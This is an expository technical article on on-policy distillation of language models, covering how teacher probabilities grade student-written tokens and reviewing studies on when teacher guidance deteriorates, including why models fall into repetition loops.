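# Unreliable teacher feedback on student-written text in on-policy distillation

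## How a teacher grades text its student has written

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and a random draw from those probabilities picks the next token. Knowledge distillation uses the probabilities of a large model, the teacher, to train a smaller and cheaper model, the student. In the older form of the technique the student learns from a fixed stock of text by the teacher or by people. In on-policy distillation the student writes the responses itself, and the teacher supplies a probability for every token in them. ("Policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for the rule by which a learner acts, and "on-policy" training uses the learner's own actions.)

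A student trained only on other writers' text has not been trained to continue from its own mistakes, although it must do so once in use, and over a long answer the errors compound. On-policy distillation provides that training with relatively little compute. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post that did much to popularise the method, cites the Qwen3 technical report, in which on-policy distillation reached 74.4% on AIME 2024, a set of American competition mathematics problems, using 1,800 hours of processor time, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% using 17,920 hours. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) and *GR-OPD* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) between them list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the model families whose developers report using the method.

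The teacher must also assign probabilities to continuations of text that it would rarely or never have produced. Its training may not have prepared it for this, and its probabilities on such text can mislead the student.

### One training step

Each training step starts with a batch of prompts, such as math problems. The student writes one or more complete responses, called rollouts, to each prompt. The training software then runs each finished rollout through the teacher. Because the rollout's tokens already exist, the teacher can compute a probability for each of them in a single pass, and only the smaller student model has to generate text token by token, which is slow. The software then compares the two models' probabilities and adjusts the student's parameters. The next step uses new rollouts from the updated student, so the text the teacher grades changes during training.

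Thinking Machines Lab's recipe can be a one-line change to an existing reinforcement-learning program. Many such programs already compare the student with a reference model to keep it from drifting too far, and the change replaces the reference model with the teacher.

The teacher grades each token by the probability it assigns to that token given the prefix, which is the prompt plus all the tokens the student wrote before it. This probability does not measure whether the prefix itself is sensible.

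### The teacher advantage

The score for a token is the difference between two logarithms:

teacher advantage = log(teacher probability) − log(student probability)

Training multiplies this number by the direction in parameter space that makes the token more likely. A positive value therefore raises the token's probability, and a negative value lowers it (Gan, Li et al., 2026, *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*). Three examples, using natural logarithms, illustrate the sizes.

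| Student probability | Teacher probability | Teacher advantage | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.05 | about −2.30 | strong push down |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | about +1.10 | push up |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | about +0.03 | almost none |

The student gives the token at 0.50 ten times the probability that the teacher does. The score does not show what the student should have written instead, a weakness that Zhang (2026) stresses in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*. Lowering the token's probability frees probability for other tokens, but a single negative number cannot direct it to the ones that the teacher rates highly. The token at 0.95 has a score close to zero because the models agree, and the score would be just as close to zero if both agreed on nonsense.

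In a real example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student with 4 billion parameters was asked how many ice cubes remain in a frying pan. The answer is none, because they melt, but the student treated the question as pure arithmetic. The teacher, with 235 billion parameters, could solve the problem, and its probabilities penalised the tokens that began the misleading phrases. The wrong final answer received no penalty because it was entirely predictable from the reasoning before it.

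What does the student receive on average? Take one prefix, let p be the student's probabilities for the next token and q the teacher's, and weight the advantage of every possible token by how often the student would draw it:

average advantage = Σ p · log(q / p) = −KL(p ‖ q)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q), is a standard measure of how far two distributions differ. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. Since log x never exceeds x − 1, the average advantage, −KL(p ‖ q), never exceeds Σ p · (q/p − 1), which is at most 1 − 1 = 0. For example, suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, with student probabilities 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30 and teacher probabilities 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35. The weighted advantages are −1.151, +0.220 and +0.046, and their sum is −0.885.

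A single token can thus score above zero, but the student's average score cannot. The average reaches its maximum of zero when the student matches the teacher. The student can still learn when the average is negative because its probabilities must sum to one, so an equal push on every token cancels out and only the differences between tokens change the student. In practice, negative scores can far outnumber positive ones. When Fu and colleagues plotted the first training iteration of a 7-billion-parameter student, most of the tokens it had sampled had negative scores, which left a small group of positively scored tokens with much of the influence over training.

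Adding up the divergences along the student's rollouts gives the method's objective, the reverse KL between student and teacher over complete responses. It is called "reverse" because it weights by the student's probabilities, whereas ordinary distillation weights by the teacher's and so penalises the student for missing anything the teacher might write. Reverse KL penalises the student for writing text to which the teacher gives low probability, and the student tends to settle on a narrower range of answers.

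### One token, k tokens or the whole vocabulary

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) defines three ways developers compute the comparison at each prefix.

The sampled-token version uses only the token that the student drew, as in the examples above. It is the most common version and takes the least compute. Its estimate of the divergence is noisy but unbiased, meaning that it averages out to the true value over many draws.

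The full-vocabulary version computes the sum over every possible token. This removes the sampling noise at each position and shows the student which alternatives the teacher gives high probability, but it uses a lot of memory. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and a response of 16,384 tokens, the length limit in the mathematics runs of Fu and colleagues, each model produces about 2.5 billion probabilities.

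Top-k versions fall in between. They keep a short list of tokens at each prefix, rescale each model's probabilities on the list to sum to one, and compute the divergence over those tokens only. Li and colleagues use the student's k most likely tokens, while Fu and colleagues use the teacher's 32 most likely. The loss doesn't directly raise or lower the probability of tokens off the list, which introduces a bias. This bias may be small when the models already resemble each other. In Li and colleagues' successful runs, the tokens that appeared on both models' lists held 97 to 99% of the probability.

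Sampled-token training can be implemented in two ways. The usual one treats the advantage as a fixed reward, as in reinforcement learning. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) instead differentiates a loss equal to half the square of the log-ratio. The gradient of this loss is the log-ratio times the gradient of the student's log-probability, which gives the same update as the reward version. Differentiating the log-ratio itself would not work, because the teacher's term is constant and the gradient of the student's term averages to zero over the student's own samples.

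The evidence is mixed on whether comparing more tokens than just the sampled one trains better students. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with OpenThinker3-7B as the teacher and averaged accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. The sampled-token version reached 36.4% and their top-k version 41.7%. Much of that gap came from certain special tokens that the two models encode differently. With those tokens excluded from both versions, sampled-token scored 40.7% and top-k 41.5%. Their top-k runs also avoided very improbable tokens when sampling rollouts, while the sampled-token baseline did not. On AIME 2024, top-k scored 23.6% against 21.6% for sampled-token when both used this restriction, and 17.7% against 20.4% when neither did. *REVO* (2026), a study of how to reuse old rollouts, found no gain from top-k over sampled tokens. However, Fu and colleagues cite reports, one of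 them from DeepSeek, in which using the full vocabulary does better than using sampled tokens.

The choice among the three versions matters less for the teacher's reliability than it might appear, because all three use the teacher's predictions after a prefix that the student wrote. Using more of the teacher's distribution captures those predictions more exactly, whether or not they are sound.

### Who gets the blame for what follows

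A token affects the objective in two ways. It has its own score, and it also decides which prefixes the student will meet next. Wang and colleagues separate the two effects. Write A(t) for the advantage of the token at position t, T for the length of the response, and g(t) for the gradient of that token's log-probability. The full update is then the average, over the student's rollouts, of

Σ g(t) · A(t) + Σ g(t) · [A(t+1) + … + A(T)]

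The left-hand sum matches the student to the teacher at each position. The right-hand sum gives each token credit or blame for all the scores after it. Scores from before position t do not contribute, because they were already fixed when the student drew its token and do not depend on which one it drew.

A sequence-level estimator keeps both sums. The common token-level estimator keeps only the left-hand sum, so each token is weighted only by its own score. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the estimator relative to the stated objective, but defend it because it reduces variance, which is how much the update changes from one batch of rollouts to the next.

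Suppose a response has T tokens, no single advantage exceeds B in size, and no gradient g(t) exceeds C. The token-level update adds T products, each at most BC, so its size is at most T·BC and its variance at most T²·B²C². The sequence-level update, in its simplest form, multiplies the sum of all advantages, at most TB, by the sum of all gradients, at most TC. Its size can therefore reach T²·BC and its variance T⁴·B²C². The variance bounds are thus O(T²) for the token-level update and O(T⁴) for the sequence-level update. When responses grow from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, the first bound rises by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of 10,000.

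These are worst cases, and real scores partly cancel. Fu and colleagues tested whether the pattern appears in training by building a toy problem, in which a student network of about 4,000 parameters moves a point along a line towards a target and is graded by teachers trained for the purpose. A discount factor set how much later scores counted towards each action, from 0 (token-level) to 1 (sequence-level). At 0, the student learned to move towards the target with all three random seeds. Near 1, it often drifted and settled in the wrong region, and in several runs the variance at 0.75 or 1 stayed at least ten times as high as at the smaller settings. The toy problem is far simpler than training a language model, but Thinking Machines Lab also report that discount factors above 0 did not improve results in practice, and they use 0.

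The drawback of this choice is that a token isn't penalized for leading to bad text. In an invented example, the student could write either of two tokens. The first has an advantage of −0.2 and begins a sound solution whose later scores sum to −1. The second has an advantage of +0.1 and begins a muddled solution whose later scores sum to −8. Token-level training makes the first token less likely and the second more likely. Including the later scores gives totals of −1.2 and −7.9, which favor the first token.

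The harm is smaller when the teacher gives a low probability to the token where the student goes wrong, as it did with the ice cubes. But the teacher's probability for a token reflects how the teacher's own text usually continues. A phrase such as "let me check this again" may be harmless from a strong model, which checks and moves on, but ruinous from a weak one that cannot stop checking, and the token's score alone does not distinguish the two cases.

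If the student could copy the teacher perfectly at every prefix, the difference between the estimators would eventually disappear, because every score would be zero under both. A much smaller student generally can't, so it has to accept some mismatches to reduce others. Something similar happens when several teachers disagree. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves that the best next-token distribution in that case blends the teachers' next-token probabilities, then weights each token by a sum over all the continuations that could follow it.

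Wang and colleagues tried to bring back some of the later scores by giving every token in a response the same credit, a weighted average of the response's scores with less weight on later positions. When they trained directly on that average, accuracy rose briefly and then fell in all five of their Qwen3 teacher–student pairs. After they measured each response partly against others to the same prompt, the method beat ordinary on-policy distillation in all five. It still falls short of full sequence-level credit, because with their default discount of 0.99, half the weight in a long response falls on the first 69 tokens.

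Adding later scores to a token's own score also helps only where the later scores are informative. If the teacher gives high probability to each token of a confused passage once it has begun, the later scores are near zero, and adding them barely lowers the score of the token that started the confusion.

### An adviser for every situation

The idea of training a learner on its own mistakes comes from robotics and game-playing. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) addresses a known defect of plain imitation. A learner that errs with probability ε in the situations an expert meets can make up to T²ε mistakes when it acts for T steps on its own, because one mistake puts it in situations the expert never showed it. The paper's algorithm, DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), lets the learner act, asks the expert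 what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, adds the answers to the training data, retrains the learner, and repeats.

DAgger guarantees that the learner's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most roughly uTε. Here ε is the error rate in the learner's own situations, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small and the excess cost grows only in proportion to T. If the expert cannot recover, u can itself grow with T, and in the worst case DAgger loses its advantage over plain imitation. One of the original tests was a racing game with a human expert, and a human driver can usually say which way to steer a car that is leaving the track.

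*On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) applied the scheme to text and called it generalised knowledge distillation (GKD). A setting between 0 and 1 fixes the share of training batches that the student writes, and the rest come from a fixed dataset. At 1, training is fully on-policy. GKD makes the same token-level simplification: it treats the sampled text as given and ignores how a change in the student would change what it writes. The students had 77 to 800 million parameters and the teacher about 3 billion. Averaged over student sizes, on-policy training improved the starting student 2.1 times as much as older distillation methods did in summarisation, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in arithmetic reasoning.

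Agarwal and colleagues assumed that the student could already write text good enough for the teacher to give feedback on, and they began every experiment with students that had been through supervised fine-tuning. Their tasks also called for fairly short outputs. A reasoning model's rollout can run to thousands of tokens, which leaves far more room for the text to drift from what the teacher would write.

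Unlike DAgger's expert, which gives the right action for the current situation, a language-model teacher in on-policy distillation only gives probabilities for the next token. Those probabilities come from training the teacher to write, not to correct. Using them as grades assumes that a model that writes well also grades well, even from the middle of a student's failed attempt. Fu and colleagues describe this as assuming that the teacher's probability for a token is a useful proxy for the quality of the whole response.

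The divergence between teacher and student can be computed at every prefix, and the update follows it whether or not the teacher's feedback there is reliable. This includes prefixes with the mistakes, unfamiliar reasoning patterns and odd token sequences that Zhang lists as hazards of student-written text. Gan and colleagues point out that a wrong answer made of phrases the teacher rates as probable can get a positive total score, while a correct answer in an unfamiliar style can get a negative one. Training then makes the wrong answer more likely and the correct answer less likely.

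## How teacher guidance deteriorates on student prefixes

Researchers who call a teacher unreliable on student text may mean any of three things, each of which needs its own test. The first is that the teacher cannot reach the right answer from where the student left off. A continuation test checks this by having the teacher finish a partial student response, which it never does during training. The second is that the teacher's scores fail to separate correct responses from incorrect ones. A grading test checks this by comparing the scores with verified answers. The third is that a student trained on the teacher's next-token probabilities does not improve, which only a training run can show. Success on one test does not guarantee success on another, and at least one teacher grades responses well but does not improve the student trained on it.

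### Taking over a half-written response

In *O²PD*, Zu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately a student and a teacher model each continued from the other's text on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Working alone, the student, Qwen3-1.7B, solved 73.8% of the problems, and the teacher, Qwen3-4B, solved 85.8%. The teacher's accuracy fell when it had to continue from the student's text, and it fell further as the student's share of the response grew. The student's accuracy rose as it continued from longer stretches of the teacher's text.

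The experiment's design accounts for part of this result. When the prefix is the student's whole response, the teacher has nothing left to write, so accuracy must fall from the teacher's 85.8% to the student's 73.8%. The student solved 369 of the 500 problems and the teacher solved 429 without a prefix, so the teacher solved at least 60 of the 131 that the student missed. Given the student's complete responses to those 131, it would solve none. A teacher that noticed every mistake and started afresh would stay near 85.8% until very late in the response. The decline at intermediate lengths shows that this teacher often fails to notice a mistake and start afresh.

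*Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of a prefix's length from the effect of its errors and found that length alone does not harm the teacher's continuation. In self-distillation, one model acts as both student and teacher, and the teacher also receives a reference solution in its prompt. The researchers sorted student responses into correct and incorrect ones, cut them at increasing lengths, and had the teacher finish them. They used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and averaged the results over four sets of math problems. The teacher's accuracy fell markedly as prefixes from incorrect responses grew longer, but stayed stable or rose with longer prefixes from correct ones.

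Some of this gap comes from sorting responses by their final outcome, since a response that ended correctly will usually have contained a sound partial solution for some time. But the teacher had a worked solution in its context throughout, so missing knowledge cannot easily explain why it continued incorrect responses to a wrong answer. The student's text seems to have influenced it more than the solution did, although the prompt's instruction to derive the answer by its own reasoning and not to copy may have weakened the solution's influence. A separate teacher has no worked solution, but it may also have different tendencies from the student, so the size of the decline may differ.

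The same study tracked the teacher's entropy, which measures how widely its probability spreads over possible next tokens. At first, a running average of entropy was almost the same on correct and incorrect responses. After the two curves crossed for the last time, around token 100 on the training data, the teacher remained less certain on the incorrect responses. Wang and colleagues take this last crossing as the point where guidance starts to deteriorate and use it to build a filter. Entropy is only indirect evidence of this, because the teacher's predictions can be good when it is uncertain and bad when it is confident.

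Li and colleagues studied much longer responses, using two models with 1.5 billion parameters each. The student was R1-Distill-1.5B, a reasoning model from DeepSeek, and the teacher, JustRL-1.5B, is the same model after further reinforcement learning. They sampled student responses to 2,000 problems and kept those longer than 16,000 tokens. They then cut these responses at several points and measured how much more often the teacher's continuation was correct than the student's. The teacher's lead fell from 37 percentage points after 1,000 tokens to 2 points after 16,000.

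Some of that fall is again unavoidable, because a longer prefix leaves less to decide. Keeping only very long responses probably also favours problems where the student was stuck. Even so, the prefixes in this test were plainly unusual for the teacher, since 16,000 tokens is far longer than its typical complete response. When Zu and colleagues measured the same two models on seven benchmarks, the teacher's responses averaged 9,308 tokens and the student's 15,627.

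In these tests, the depth at which teachers fail depends on the models, the problems and whether the student has already made a mistake. JustRL-1.5B could still help a great deal after 1,000 tokens, ten times the cut-off in the self-distillation study.

### Separating correct from incorrect responses

A teacher that cannot correct a failed response might still detect the failure. In *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, Ding and Zhang (2026) tested this using Qwen3-1.7B as the student, with its long "thinking" mode switched off. For each of 500 problems, they sampled one correct and one incorrect response and measured the teacher advantage on the tokens of the boxed final answer. They counted the signal as noisy when a correct answer had a negative advantage or an incorrect answer had a positive one.

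The noise rate rose with teacher size, from 30.6% for a teacher with 4 billion parameters to 34.7% for one with 30 billion and 50.6% for one with 235 billion. Taken at face value, the last figure means the largest teacher grades no better than chance. The two larger teachers, 30B-A3B and 235B-A22B, use only about 3 and 22 billion of their parameters for any one token.

The 4B teacher gave negative scores to 20.4% of the correct answers and positive scores to 40.8% of the incorrect ones, so the sign of its score helped distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The 235B teacher gave negative scores to 97.8% of the correct answers and 96.6% of the incorrect ones. Because it scored nearly every answer negatively, it would be wrong about half the time on a sample with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers.

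This doesn't show that the 235B teacher can't tell the two apart, because zero is a poor dividing line for these scores. The student's average advantage can never be positive, although that alone doesn't make most individual scores negative. A score is negative whenever the student is more confident in its answer than the teacher is, whether the answer is right or wrong. An invented example with four answers shows this effect.

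| Answer | Student probability | Teacher probability | Teacher advantage | Sign test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 | counts as noise |
| Correct | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.12 | counts as noise |
| Incorrect | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.08 | agrees |
| Incorrect | 0.70 | 0.02 | −3.56 | agrees |

The sign test gives a noise rate of 50% here, even though both correct answers score well above both incorrect ones. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, while this teacher has an AUROC of 1 because it separates the correct and incorrect answers perfectly.

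If a grader keeps only the sign of each score and the sample is evenly split, AUROC equals one minus the noise rate. Ding and Zhang's results then convert to AUROCs of about 0.69, 0.65 and 0.49 for the three teachers. Including the sizes of the scores could raise or lower these figures, and for the 235B teacher the sizes contain nearly all the information.

A wrong sign also matters less in training when the advantage is small, because the update is proportional to it. If the student gives a correct answer a probability of 0.9999 and the teacher gives it 0.9990, the advantage is −0.0009, which counts fully as noise but barely changes the student. With the 4B teacher, Ding and Zhang found that 51.7% of tokens over whole responses had an even smaller advantage, below 0.0001 in absolute value.

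Another limitation is that Ding and Zhang graded only the final-answer tokens, because there is no agreed standard for scoring the steps before them. But a wrong answer often follows from wrong reasoning, as in the frying-pan problem. A teacher that scores a wrong boxed answer positively may still have strongly penalized the mistake that led to it, hundreds of tokens earlier.

Li and colleagues avoided both problems by averaging the teacher advantage over every token in a response and then testing how well the averages ranked the responses. They again used R1-Distill-1.5B as the student, with two teachers. Training with JustRL-1.5B improves this student, but training with R1-Distill-7B, a larger model from the student's own family, does not. The AUROC for separating the student's correct and incorrect responses was 0.73 with JustRL-1.5B and 0.75 with R1-Distill-7B, so the teacher that did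 not improve the student separated them just as well.

An AUROC of 0.75 leaves a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order. The comparison also pooled responses to different problems, and easy problems may produce responses that are both correct and close to what the teacher would write. Some of the correlation could reflect the difficulty of the problem rather than the quality of the response. Ding and Zhang's pairs are better in this respect because both responses come from the same problem. Averaging over whole responses and ranking them within each problem would combine the strengths of the two designs, and could settle whether larger teachers grade worse. There is fair evidence that teachers of up to 7 billion parameters can grade responses roughly, but no good evidence either way for the 235B model.

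A teacher can grade responses well and still fail to improve the student, because token-level training uses each token's own score rather than the average over the response, and the updates from individual tokens can partly cancel. Li and colleagues suggest that this happened with R1-Distill-7B. Late in training, its scores on tokens that both teacher and student rated likely were larger than those from JustRL-1.5B, but the resulting updates were persistently smaller. They did not check whether the updates from individual tokens conflicted, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

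### When the advice improves the student

The clearest evidence on the value of next-token advice comes from training the same student with different teachers. R1-Distill-1.5B closed more than 80% of the accuracy gap to JustRL-1.5B when trained with it as the teacher. It did not improve when the teacher was R1-Distill-7B, which scores slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B on mathematics. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern with R1-Distill-7B as the student. It improved under Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, which is R1-Distill-7B after further reinforcement learning, but hardly improved under the larger R1-Distill-14B.

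The successful and failing runs also differed in overlap ratio, the share of the student's k most likely next tokens that are also among the teacher's k most likely. With k = 16, the ratio rose from about 72% to above 91% when JustRL-1.5B was the teacher but stagnated when R1-Distill-7B was the teacher.

The ratio rises partly because training is working, since the objective rewards the student for matching the teacher. The rise does not show that what the student matched was worth learning. In a more informative experiment, Li and colleagues restricted the training loss to tokens on both models' lists and got nearly the full benefit. Restricting it to tokens on only one of the lists worked much less well. The useful feedback therefore seems to concern the choice among continuations that are already plausible under both models, which would explain why a teacher that writes very differently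 from the student helps less.

Li and colleagues tested how much shared habits matter by using two Qwen3-4B teachers with the same student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had only been pretrained on general text. One teacher was the standard Qwen3-4B in non-thinking mode, and the other was the 4B base model after reinforcement learning with GRPO. The two teachers performed about equally well on mathematics, but the GRPO teacher had a higher overlap ratio with the student at the start and produced a consistently better student. The overlap ratios later converged, but the difference in accuracy remained.

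Some of the GRPO teacher's lead in this comparison may come from familiar problems, because the researchers had trained it on DAPO-Math-17K, the same collection they then used for distillation. In a separate experiment with the same teacher and student, distilling on DAPO-Math-17K gave better results than distilling on unfamiliar problems from a different collection. It also gave a lower overlap ratio, although the student put more of its probability on the tokens the models did share. A high overlap ratio is therefore not a reliable measure of good guidance, even within one teacher–student pair.

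Li and colleagues provide better evidence that compatibility matters, because they changed it while keeping the teacher fixed. They fine-tuned the student on 200,000 responses written by the standard Qwen3-4B teacher before starting on-policy distillation. Overlap started much higher and final accuracy was better than without this warm start. The extra training data could account for some of the gain, but the result also suggests that unreliable advice often depends on both the teacher and the student, and that preparing the student can make the same teacher more useful.

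A teacher's feedback can also harm the student when the student's text has no obvious flaws. Li and colleagues used R1-Distill-1.5B to teach JustRL-1.5B, a stronger model that had been trained from it with reinforcement learning. The student lost almost all of its gains from that training. It fell to about the same level when they used R1-Distill-7B as the teacher, even though that model scores slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B. The most likely reason is that the 7B model's next-token preferences on this student's text closely resemble those of R1-Distill-1.5B, even though the 7B model performs better when it generates its own text.

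### Whether the student needs the teacher's judgement

Ding and Zhang compared ordinary on-policy distillation with two other runs, one using only responses with noisy final-answer scores and the other using only responses without them. All three runs reached similar accuracy on AIME 2024 after a similar number of steps.

The result is weaker evidence that noise is harmless than it appears. The researchers classified a response as noisy from its final answer alone, but training still used the teacher's scores on all the tokens before it, so the noisy group may have received good feedback on most of its reasoning. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems, and with four attempts at each, chance can move accuracy by several points.

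In a second experiment, Ding and Zhang removed the teacher and gave a fixed score of −0.5 to the 20% of sampled tokens that the student had considered least likely. All other tokens received no training signal. The student improved about as much as it did with the 4B teacher, whereas a fixed score of +0.2 on the same tokens reduced its output to garbled text. Penalizing unlikely tokens moves probability to likelier ones. Ding and Zhang argue that this shift, rather than knowledge from the teacher, accounts for much of the benefit of on-policy distillation.

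Pushing down unlikely tokens cannot be the whole explanation, because the results in Li and colleagues' experiments depended heavily on which teacher supplied the scores. If nothing else mattered, R1-Distill-7B should have helped the student as JustRL-1.5B did, and JustRL-1.5B should not have regressed almost exactly to its earlier level.

The choice of student may explain the disagreement. Ding and Zhang trained Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode off, and its responses grew to about 12,000 tokens during training. Their final teacher-free method, which applies the strongest training signal where the student is uncertain, raised average accuracy on three competition sets from 9.6% to 35.8%. The untrained model scores 35.2% with thinking mode on. Much of the gain may therefore come from recovering the student's existing ability to reason at length, which would hardly require a teacher. R1-Distill-1.5B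 already reasons at length, so it has less of this ability to recover and can learn more from a good teacher.

### Scores near the end of a response

Fu and colleagues also grouped sampled tokens by position and plotted the gap between the teacher's and student's log-probabilities. Several of the later groups had longer lower tails, meaning they contained more tokens to which the teacher assigned a much lower probability than the student did.

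Fu and colleagues interpret this as a noisier signal and suggest that sharply peaked teacher distributions make the noise worse. For instance, if the teacher puts nearly all its probability on one token and assigns 0.0001 to a token that the student sampled with probability 0.10, the advantage is −6.9, even if both tokens would have worked equally well. But an extreme negative score can also be appropriate when the token is bad. The plot shows that the models disagree more strongly at some later positions, but it doesn't show which of them is right.

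Zu and colleagues report a seemingly opposite trend in their models, with average reverse KL highest near the start of the response and declining towards the end, both before and after training. The two findings are compatible because the average can shrink even as the tail becomes more extreme. For example, a hundred tokens that each score −0.3 have a larger average penalty than a hundred tokens of which one scores −10 and the rest zero, which average −0.1 but have a more extreme tail.

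The measurements also cover different tokens. Zu and colleagues compared the models only on the teacher's 16 most likely tokens. When the student samples a token to which the teacher gives almost no probability, that token is usually not among the 16, so the loss does not directly include its score. Their responses were also shorter, with a training limit of 4,096 tokens compared with about 16,000 for Fu and colleagues. Low divergence late in a response does not by itself show that the teacher's guidance is still reliable, because the teacher may just be continuing the student's mistaken or repetitive text.

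Training results are a better guide to whether teacher feedback late in a response helps. Zu and colleagues applied the distillation loss to only the first fifth or only the last fifth of each response. Training on the first fifth gave higher accuracy than training on the whole response, and training on the last fifth gave lower accuracy. Training on the first fifth also raised agreement with the teacher on later parts of the response, which had received no direct training.

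This could happen even if the teacher's late feedback was correct. Early tokens influence everything that follows, and the teacher's and student's predictions differed more there, so the student could learn more from the same number of tokens. If the late feedback was sound, it is harder to explain why adding the remaining four-fifths made the result worse. However, the study does not separate the effect of bad feedback from the effect of spreading each update over many more positions.

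Li and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained R1-Distill-1.5B on JustRL-1.5B's scores for 200 steps with different maximum response lengths. Maximums of 500 and 1,000 tokens gave the student too little to learn from. Maximums of 3,000 and 7,000 worked best, although both models' responses average more than 7,000 tokens in Zu and colleagues' benchmarks. At 10,000 and 15,000 tokens, accuracy levelled off or declined. Late in these runs, the overlap ratio dropped sharply and the size of the updates spiked.

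In the 15,000-token run, the student's entropy rose between steps 180 and 250, first at the last positions in the response and then at progressively earlier ones. The teacher's entropy followed a similar pattern. Li and colleagues think that unfamiliar prefixes made the teacher's scores noisier, which then destabilised the student. Alternatively, the student may have begun to write confused text first, which made the teacher uncertain. In either case, the noisier scores and the confused text would then make each other worse.

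The best-supported finding is that teachers lose the ability to rescue a response that has gone wrong, which three studies found with different models and methods. There is also reasonable evidence that training on very late positions can do harm, although poor guidance may not be the only cause. The claim that larger teachers grade student text worse rests on a sign test that cannot support it. A stronger teacher can give poor guidance even when its scores rank whole responses correctly, so neither a high benchmark score nor a good AUROC is enough to show that a teacher will help. All of this evidence comes from mathematics, and almost all of it is from students with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

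## Why teachers give high probability to loops and inherited errors

A language model's probability for a token estimates how likely that token is to come next in the text. Pretraining rewards accurate prediction on good and bad text alike, so a capable model predicts more confusion after a confused argument and another duplicate after a list of duplicates. The teacher's probabilities work as grades while the student's text is sound, because likely continuations of sound text are mostly sound too. But after a bad passage, the most likely continuation is often more of the same, and the student gets a good score for writing it.

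A teacher's probability for a response can be a poor guide to whether the response is correct. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) compares correct and wrong responses to the same prompt by their distillation loss, the reverse KL over the whole response. On some tasks, the wrong response had the lower loss in more than half of the comparisons. Doubling the teacher's size reduced that share by only a few percentage points, and some larger teachers favoured wrong responses more. The loss also depends on the student's probabilities, so it does not isolate the teacher's contribution. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) chose between rewritten prompts using a score based on a teacher's likelihood. The score had a rank correlation of −0.41 with the correctness of the answers, so higher-scoring rewrites tended to go with wrong answers.

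### How a phrase turns into a loop

Suppose a student model writes "So x must be positive" while solving an equation. The first time, the sentence is one of many reasonable continuations, and both the student and the teacher spread their probability over several of them. Some lines later, the student begins the sentence again. The context now contains an earlier copy, so both models give the rest of the sentence a higher probability than before. Each new copy raises the probability further, and after a dozen copies both models give every token in the sentence a probability close to 1.

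The student and teacher disagree less as the loop continues. Consider an invented example in which each token either repeats the loop or leaves it. At first, the student gives repetition a probability of 0.60 and the teacher gives it 0.30, so the reverse KL is 0.19. Much later, the probabilities are 0.999 and 0.998, and the reverse KL is 0.0003. The teacher is still twice as likely as the student to leave the loop, but this difference has almost no effect on the average score.

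The tendency is much older than on-policy distillation. In 2020, Holtzman and colleagues made it widely known as "neural text degeneration", the bland and repetitive text that models produce when they pick only the most probable tokens. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) credit Holtzman's team with noticing that repetition can make further repetition more likely. To measure this effect, they trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 sentences from books and 1,000 strings of random words, repeated each one 100 times, and recorded the probability the model gave to every token in every copy.

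When a sentence had appeared once before, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. The average probability rose with further copies until it levelled off. This happened even with random words, so the text does not have to make sense. The probability rose faster for sentences that were more probable to begin with, which is a problem for distillation because a student usually writes sentences to which it assigns high probability. The model is very unlikely to have learned this tendency from frequent examples, since immediately repeated sentences make up only 0.02% of its training text. Fine-tuning it to lower the probability of each successive copy reduced repetition substantially, so the tendency is not an unavoidable property of such models.

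Xu and colleagues suggest that the model learns a shortcut: when the current words match an earlier passage, it copies whatever followed them there. This is useful in ordinary text, because names and formulas recur. Researchers have described components that do this kind of copying in transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models. One such component, an *induction head*, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that came after it. Induction heads are a plausible cause of loops, but Xu and colleagues measured only the model's output probabilities, which cannot show what mechanism produced them.

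### Recent reasoning models still loop

Loops became rarer as models grew and their training data improved, but they returned with reasoning models, whose long solutions contain much legitimate checking and backtracking. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on AIME 2024 and 2025 problems. They counted a response as looping if the same 30-gram, a run of 30 consecutive words or tokens, appeared at least 20 times.

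All nine models looped at low temperature, a setting that makes a model mostly choose its most probable tokens. R1-Distill-1.5B looped in 76% of its responses, and the 32-billion-parameter model of the same family looped in 37%. Most models looped more on harder problems. Higher temperatures removed most of the loops. Pipis and colleagues also saw the pattern that Xu and colleagues had measured, in which the model's probabilities looked fairly normal at the start of a loop and became more concentrated as the text repeated.

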